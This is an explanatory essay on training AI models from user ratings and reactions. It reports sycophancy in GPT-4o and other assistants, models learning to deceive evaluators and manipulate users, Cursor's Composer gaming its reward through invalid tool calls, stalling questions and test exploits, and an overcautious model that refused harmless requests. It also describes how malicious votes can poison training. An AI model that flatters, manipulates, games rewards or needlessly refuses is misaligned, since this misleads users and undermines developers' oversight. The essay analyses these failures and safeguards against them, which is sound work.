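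OpenAI's release process missed the sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI trusted the trial over the experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

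That trial could not have been a good safeguard, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to training. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-up, a rise in thumbs-up can't show whether the model became more useful or more agreeable.

In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is the best-known example of training on user ratings going wrong, but it is weaker evidence of cause than Meta's trial. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

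### Do people want to be flattered?

Training on approval can select sycophancy only if people approve of it. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 assistants endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the assistants did so 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users described a quarrel and the community judged them to be in the wrong, the assistants still took their side in 51% of cases.

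The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that didn't simply side with them. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did. People who talked to it were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways. They also trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. In a preprint under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality.

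People also choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

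The main counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made a range of economic choices, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary assistant, chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, or decided alone.

The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet after using it, people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together in their views, and they answered questions with a correct solution more accurately. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart. The benefit of the assistant's information seems to have outweighed the harm from its slant.

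Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they would pay less to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. People preferred roughly today's level of sycophancy both to much less of it, in the study by Cheng and colleagues, and to much more, in the study by Conlon and Schwardmann. Users may prefer a certain amount of flattery, which current assistants already supply. If so, training on approval would keep an assistant near that amount and counteract attempts to reduce it, but would not make the assistant ever more sycophantic.

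The kind of decision probably matters as well, since people's self-respect is more often at stake in a quarrel with a sister than in a stock market forecast. But sycophancy can also do harm on practical questions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic help misled people who were solving problems.

Ratings of real conversations show the same tendency as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case, which risked giving the user a false picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

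They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its moral judgements against their own values, as when a person sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy against them doesn't see that belief as a mistake, so they have no reason to mark the conversation down.

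These are correlations, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The ratings also can't show what the same users would have thought of a different reply.

### Training for engagement

Besides approval, a company can reward an assistant for keeping users in a conversation or bringing them back, which is closer to what earns the company money. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with users coming back. New users whose share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. But this was only a correlation, and rewarding hearts produced an assistant that kept trying to end the conversation. Users may give hearts because they already like the product, in which case getting more hearts wouldn't necessarily bring them back.

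*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model built for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over nine months of repeated training, engagement rose and the model broke its instructions 78% less often. It also became preachy, overused emojis and refused harmless requests, but later rounds corrected these faults. This is evidence against the idea that training for engagement must make a model steadily worse, though preachiness and emojis are easy to notice. The growth figures also don't show whether users ended up better off, worse off or lonelier, because engagement could rise in any of these cases.

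Experiments that reward influence over an audience are more worrying. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models trained to win over simulated audiences in tasks such as selling products became slightly more successful and much more deceptive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded two small Qwen models only for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. After training, the models used over 25% more manipulative or otherwise harmful strategies and made up facts more than four times as often. Some of the made-up facts may have been ordinary errors, but the reward did not penalise them.

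Neither experiment used ratings from an assistant's real users, but both are relevant because a reward for changing what someone thinks or does doesn't penalize lying. A reward for retention wouldn't either. The developers of a well-being assistant acknowledge this risk in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They reward retention only alongside signs of therapeutic progress, and warn that the same method would work for engagement alone.

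### Users and paid raters

A developer can't avoid sycophancy just by hiring people to compare replies instead of using its users' feedback. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 study led by Mrinank Sharma, who also led the study of Claude conversations. It found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents the same result as evidence that human judgement contributes to sycophancy.

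Reward models learn the preference for agreement. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several new replies made agreement more common, and choosing from more replies strengthened the effect. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made the model more truthful. Reward models can learn other shortcuts too, and those that Verhoeven and colleagues studied favoured length and compliance.

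Models can also learn to fool paid raters. Williams and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which models trained on outside evaluators' judgements learned to convince those evaluators that wrong answers were right.

User feedback differs from paid raters' feedback mainly in how much the model knows about the person giving it. A paid rater usually judges a stranger's conversation, so the model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users rate conversations in which their own messages reveal their fears, opinions and weak points. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found depends on the model having such information about the person rating it. It could also arise with paid raters who chat with the model themselves, as they have in some projects.

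Users may also be more biased than independent raters when judging replies to their own questions. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it, while an independent rater may know the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues therefore predict that training will produce more sycophancy if the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but they haven't tested this.

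Sharma and colleagues come closest to comparing users' ratings with a standard reward model. They tested an Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change how often replies were harmful. By contrast, thumbs-up rates were higher for real conversations with this kind of risk. The comparison is loose, because the reward model was tested on artificial prompts while the ratings came from real conversations, but it suggests that a developer would do worse by training directly on the ratings than by using a standard reward model.

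Only some of the behaviour in this section can be attributed to user data with any confidence. Meta's trial changed only the weight on predicted hearts, so that change caused the goodbyes and the missing questions. For GPT-4o, the evidence is OpenAI's own diagnosis. The general tendency to agree with users has several sources, including paid raters.

### When approval tracks usefulness

Defenders of user feedback can fairly reply that people usually know when an assistant has helped them. OpenAI says in its account of the GPT-4o failure that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", as Nadia's did. Han and colleagues found that their rewards for hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, and that people also gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues also argue that paid experts follow researchers' guidelines, which may not reflect what users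 need.

The selection formula applies equally when users approve of good behaviour more often. If 62% of users approved of the reply that asked about medication and 55% approved of the reassurance, the same training would make the assistant ask about medication in 80% of cases.

Training on user approval may not make a model more sycophantic, even if users prefer agreement in most comparisons. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, lopsided choices count for more than close ones. Suppose people choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be obviously dangerous. The average reward would then slightly favour correcting the user, and gentle training would make the model less sycophantic.

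This depends on users recognizing the danger. A programmer can run the code, and a traveller will eventually find out that there is no booking, though perhaps only after rating the conversation, but nobody can run a test on advice about a marriage. Willison, who writes a blog about AI models, quotes a 2026 finding by Anthropic that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These two subjects stood out from the rest, and people can't easily check an answer in either.

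Health advice falls in between, because users often find out whether it was right after they have rated it. Suppose reassurance is harmless for 95 of every 100 people who send a message like Nadia's first one, while the other five need a doctor soon. If everyone rates the reply immediately, 62 approve. If the developer waits a month, and those of the five who had approved change their minds, approval of the reassuring reply falls to about 59%. That is still above 55%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the assistant would keep giving that reply more than two-thirds of the time. The approval rate counts each of the five as one dissatisfied user, regardless of how ill they became.

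## Can user feedback be used without those effects?

A thumbs-down on the coffee advice shows a developer only that Nadia disliked it. In her next message, she added her dose and her mother's death at 49, which the advice hadn't taken into account. Corrections like this are the main advantage of real conversations over other training data. A developer can use them without rewarding whatever pleased the user, but the measured gains are modest and corrections bring problems of their own.

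Users also retry with feedback much more often than they praise a reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. Users retried with feedback in 26.5% of messages and praised the reply in 1.25%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

### Learning from corrections

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use feedback from users' conversations. GPT-4 searched WildChat for messages from dissatisfied users, summarized what each user had wanted, and wrote a new reply to match. The researchers paired each new reply with the one that had dissatisfied the user, which gave them 20,281 preference pairs.

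Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Microsoft's small Phi 3 model from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's replies with a reference model's. But Phi 3 reached 32.5% when it trained on a similar number of pairs that GPT-4 had both written and judged, with no users involved. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from GPT-4's writing. When the models wrote their own pairs, training on real feedback scored 1 to 4 points higher than training on artificial feedback.

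Jin and colleagues separated the two effects more cleanly. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and then trained the model on each set of rewrites using a version of DPO. In one test, on later conversations from 100 WildChat users, an AI judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's tastes into account.

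| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's replies | Wins on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Rewriting alone accounts for about 14 of the 20 points gained on the first test. The feedback added nearly 6 more on that test but almost nothing on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge isn't told who is asking. This suggests that the feedback mostly taught the model what particular people like. The same method also raised average accuracy on science and mathematics benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated and pointed out faulty steps more reliably than most people would.

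Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on the answers. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints usually raised the models' scores on the short questions of MT-Bench. Vicuna, one of the two models, scored 6.86 out of 10 with the complaints and 6.38 without them when trained on WildChat data. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

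Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the judges instead in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked models to revise 1,000 replies that real users had criticized. Gemini 3 Flash addressed the criticism in 89% of cases when it could see the user's message and in 70% when it couldn't. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. For the cases in which only the revision made with the feedback had solved the problem, the researchers asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose correctly in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's.

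This is a plausible reason why benchmarks with AI judges undervalue feedback, and Shi and colleagues had seen something similar. GPT-4 often failed to prefer the reply that fitted a user's wishes until they gave it a list of those wishes. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that the WildBench result is wrong. Their measurements on real conversations are also uncertain, because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the AI about whether a revision had solved the problem. Agreement was high for replies in which the researchers had planted the errors. For those replies, the feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%.

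Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites. They calculate how likely the model was to write each token of its reply, then calculate it again with the user's next message added to the prompt. Training adjusts each token according to the difference:

$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the probability the model first gave to the token at position $i$, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is the probability it gives once it has seen the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. Once the model has seen the complaint, the probability of continuing after "yes" might fall from 60% to 10%. $A_i$ is then about −1.8, and training makes the extra words less likely. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved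 by about 1 to 3 points on each of five tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding questions.

The method uses no ratings, but it could still make a model sycophantic. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the satisfaction of the user in the conversation, which is much the same as maximizing approval. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, and the model tends to back down in response to such complaints, this training would teach it to give the false answer from the start.

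Corrections also contain facts that the earlier prompt didn't. If a model uses what Nadia said next to rewrite the reply to her opening message, the new reply may mention her mother's death before she has brought it up. Training on the opening message paired with that reply could teach the assistant to invent family histories. It would also put a secret in the reply that isn't in the prompt, as was the case when OpenAI's models memorized canaries. The developer could avoid both problems by having the rewritten reply ask about family history instead of stating it.

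### Outcomes instead of opinions

In programming, a developer can often see whether a reply was useful from what the user did with it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

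$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The model trained this way in 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Programmers sometimes accept code and then delete it, so it is better to check whether the code survives than whether it was accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in accepted characters that programmers kept and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Cursor also tracks survival for its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as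 every five hours. In a controlled trial, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed that by changing the reward.

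Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice. That is convincing for a broken tool call, but much less so for code that runs well and contains a security hole, which could go unnoticed for years. Automatic tests don't remove the problem either, since Cursor reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, found ways to game training that rewarded passing tests.

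Developers can't see the outcome of most conversations, and often users can't either. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how much this matters, using very small Qwen3 models and simulated users. Each model worked on tasks during the day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In some runs, a separate model chose those attempts by reading the users' reactions.

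On shopping tasks, the users knew whether they had received the right item. An early version of the reaction-reader wrongly counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five assistants that relied on it collapsed. With the final version, four out of five performed almost as well as if they had trained on the true outcomes, at least for two weeks. By day 60, the assistants using it no longer did better than models that judged their own work, apparently because the reader accepted too few examples.

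On customer-service tasks, the users saw only the conversation and couldn't check whether the assistant had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it. Nadia likewise thanked her assistant before anyone had examined her heart. Real assistants are far larger, but even a larger model can't learn from a user's thanks what the user didn't know.

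### Whose feedback counts

Few users leave feedback, and those who do aren't typical. In Meta's trial, about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. Shi and colleagues found users expressing dissatisfaction in 13,582 WildChat conversations and satisfaction in only 5,447, so a model trained on such messages learns mostly from annoyed users. The praise is biased too. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

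Different products also attract users with different tastes. Jin and colleagues estimated that 84.5% of a sample of WildChat users preferred serious, formal replies and only 4.9% preferred casual, humorous ones. Meta's users tended to give hearts to cheerful replies and ones with exclamation marks. A developer that trained on one group's feedback and assumed it showed what all users want would be wrong about the other group.

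People who opt out of training have less influence on the assistant, as do businesses whose accounts developers exclude by default. None of these studies measured how these users differ from everyone else. People who opt out presumably care more about privacy and may have more sensitive questions. If so, the assistant would learn least about sensitive questions, where mistakes do the most harm.

Heavy users can outweigh everyone else. Suppose 990 people rate one reply a month and another ten rate 100 each. Those ten supply 1,000 of the 1,990 ratings, or just over half. If the developer counts at most five ratings per person, their share falls to 50 out of 1,040, or about 5%. A cap like this might even improve the model. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users who contributed a few conversations each than from an equally large dataset from ten heavy users.

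Even sincere feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified 48% as useful to everyone who asked the same question. If a developer trained an assistant on the rest without knowing who had written it, the assistant would learn to apply one person's preferences to others, for example by giving vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

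### Deliberate steering

Some users may distort training on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with an ordinary account who can only send messages and vote on replies. The attacker can't write the replies used in training, but can vote for false or harmful ones when the model produces them. The researchers simulated this with Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by mixing 200 malicious votes with 1,800 ordinary ones.

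After training, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. In a separate experiment, it used an insecure coding pattern in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming questions. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer running routine checks could miss the attack.

Ordinary votes did little to dilute the malicious ones. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose fake financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the malicious votes all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

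Planting a fact was much harder when the model answered in its own words. At the usual volumes, the invented animal and the fake news had no effect on open-ended answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, false content appeared in 16% of answers. With DPO, the reported effects were only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, though Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to those with KTO, their main training method. The attack is most credible where it strengthens a habit the model already has, such as writing sloppy code. Commercial developers may filter votes in ways the researchers couldn't test.

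Other research has found that poisoning a small share of preference data can change a model's behaviour. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which tampering with 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant hidden behaviour through DPO, and another in which swapping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a malicious annotator who made a model's replies longer without much affecting its other behaviour. But these attackers generally have more control over the data than a user does. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites a proof that an attacker who adds false examples may need a great many of them.

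### Which safeguards help?

Limiting the number of ratings each person can submit is easy to implement and makes it harder for one person to steer the model. With a cap of five, someone would need 20 accounts to submit 100 ratings. But none of these studies tested a cap against an attack, and a cap only works if opening accounts is difficult. Per-user differential privacy would provably limit each user's influence on the model, but would somewhat reduce its quality. Neither measure affects a preference that most users share. If 62% of people like being reassured about palpitations, they would still be the majority under a cap.

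Training methods that tolerate bad labels may also help. Most of those listed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* assume that the errors are random, but an attacker's errors all push the model in the same direction. The paper proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of deliberately swapped labels.

Developers can also add separate rewards or penalties for qualities that approval doesn't measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that started asking unnecessary questions after training on tasks where some questions were needed. Its developers added two automated graders, one to detect padding, such as needless questions, and one to detect withheld answers. They set the strength of each penalty according to how often its grader agreed with human labels, then multiplied the preference reward by the results. The model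 then asked unnecessary questions less often.

A penalty is harder to outweigh when it multiplies the reward than when it subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose a needless question halves the reward. A reply that would have scored 0.8 then loses 0.4, and a more appealing one that would have scored 1 loses 0.5. If the penalty were a fixed 0.1, the more appealing reply would still score 0.9 and beat a reply that scored 0.8 without a needless question.

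The same design could penalize false or flattering statements, but those graders didn't target honesty. Separate rewards also aren't enough on their own. Meta kept its rewards for helpfulness and safety when it added hearts, and OpenAI kept its primary reward when it added thumbs ratings to GPT-4o, but both assistants got worse. Developers also have to know whether to encourage or discourage a behavior. Composer and Beam asked too many questions, while Meta's heart-trained models asked too few, and penalizing all questions would have made the reply to Nadia's first message worse.

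Rewriting a reply before training on it keeps the model from simply copying whatever the user liked. This works much better if the developer then filters the rewrites for quality. The rewrites that Jin and colleagues made improved their model by 23.4 points on the user-based test with a filter, but by only 2.5 points without one. Their filter relied on reward models, which are biased toward long and compliant replies, among other biases. Shi and colleagues told the models writing their preferred replies to keep them safe, but warn that this doesn't always work. Rewriting should also weaken the voting attack, though a user could still mislead the rewriter with a false correction.

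Testing for sycophancy before release is an obvious precaution, and the GPT-4o update got through partly because OpenAI didn't do it. Frequent training need not prevent testing. Cursor runs a set of tests on each new version of Composer, even when it releases several in a day. But tests detect only the problems they cover. The model that Williams and colleagues had trained to exploit 2% of its users showed no problem on standard sycophancy benchmarks. A useful test would include whatever triggers this behaviour, such as saved notes describing a lonely or gullible person, and compare the model's replies with those it gives everyone else.

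The most cautious option is to use chats only for evaluation. Reviewers might notice that many people have to volunteer their family history before they get good advice, and then write new training examples in which the assistant asks for it. The model would never train on Nadia's words, and nobody's vote would directly change its weights. Shi and colleagues show how a developer could build a test from chats. They grouped similar requests, selected 540 in which the user's wishes resembled others in the group, and gave an AI judge a checklist of those wishes. The judge agreed with human reviewers 57% of the time, not far below the 63% at which the reviewers agreed with each other.

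The company would still have to store the chats and let people read them. Evaluation can also bring back the pressure to please users. If a company trains ten versions of an assistant and releases the one that users like best, it is still selecting for approval, though more weakly than if it had trained on the ratings.
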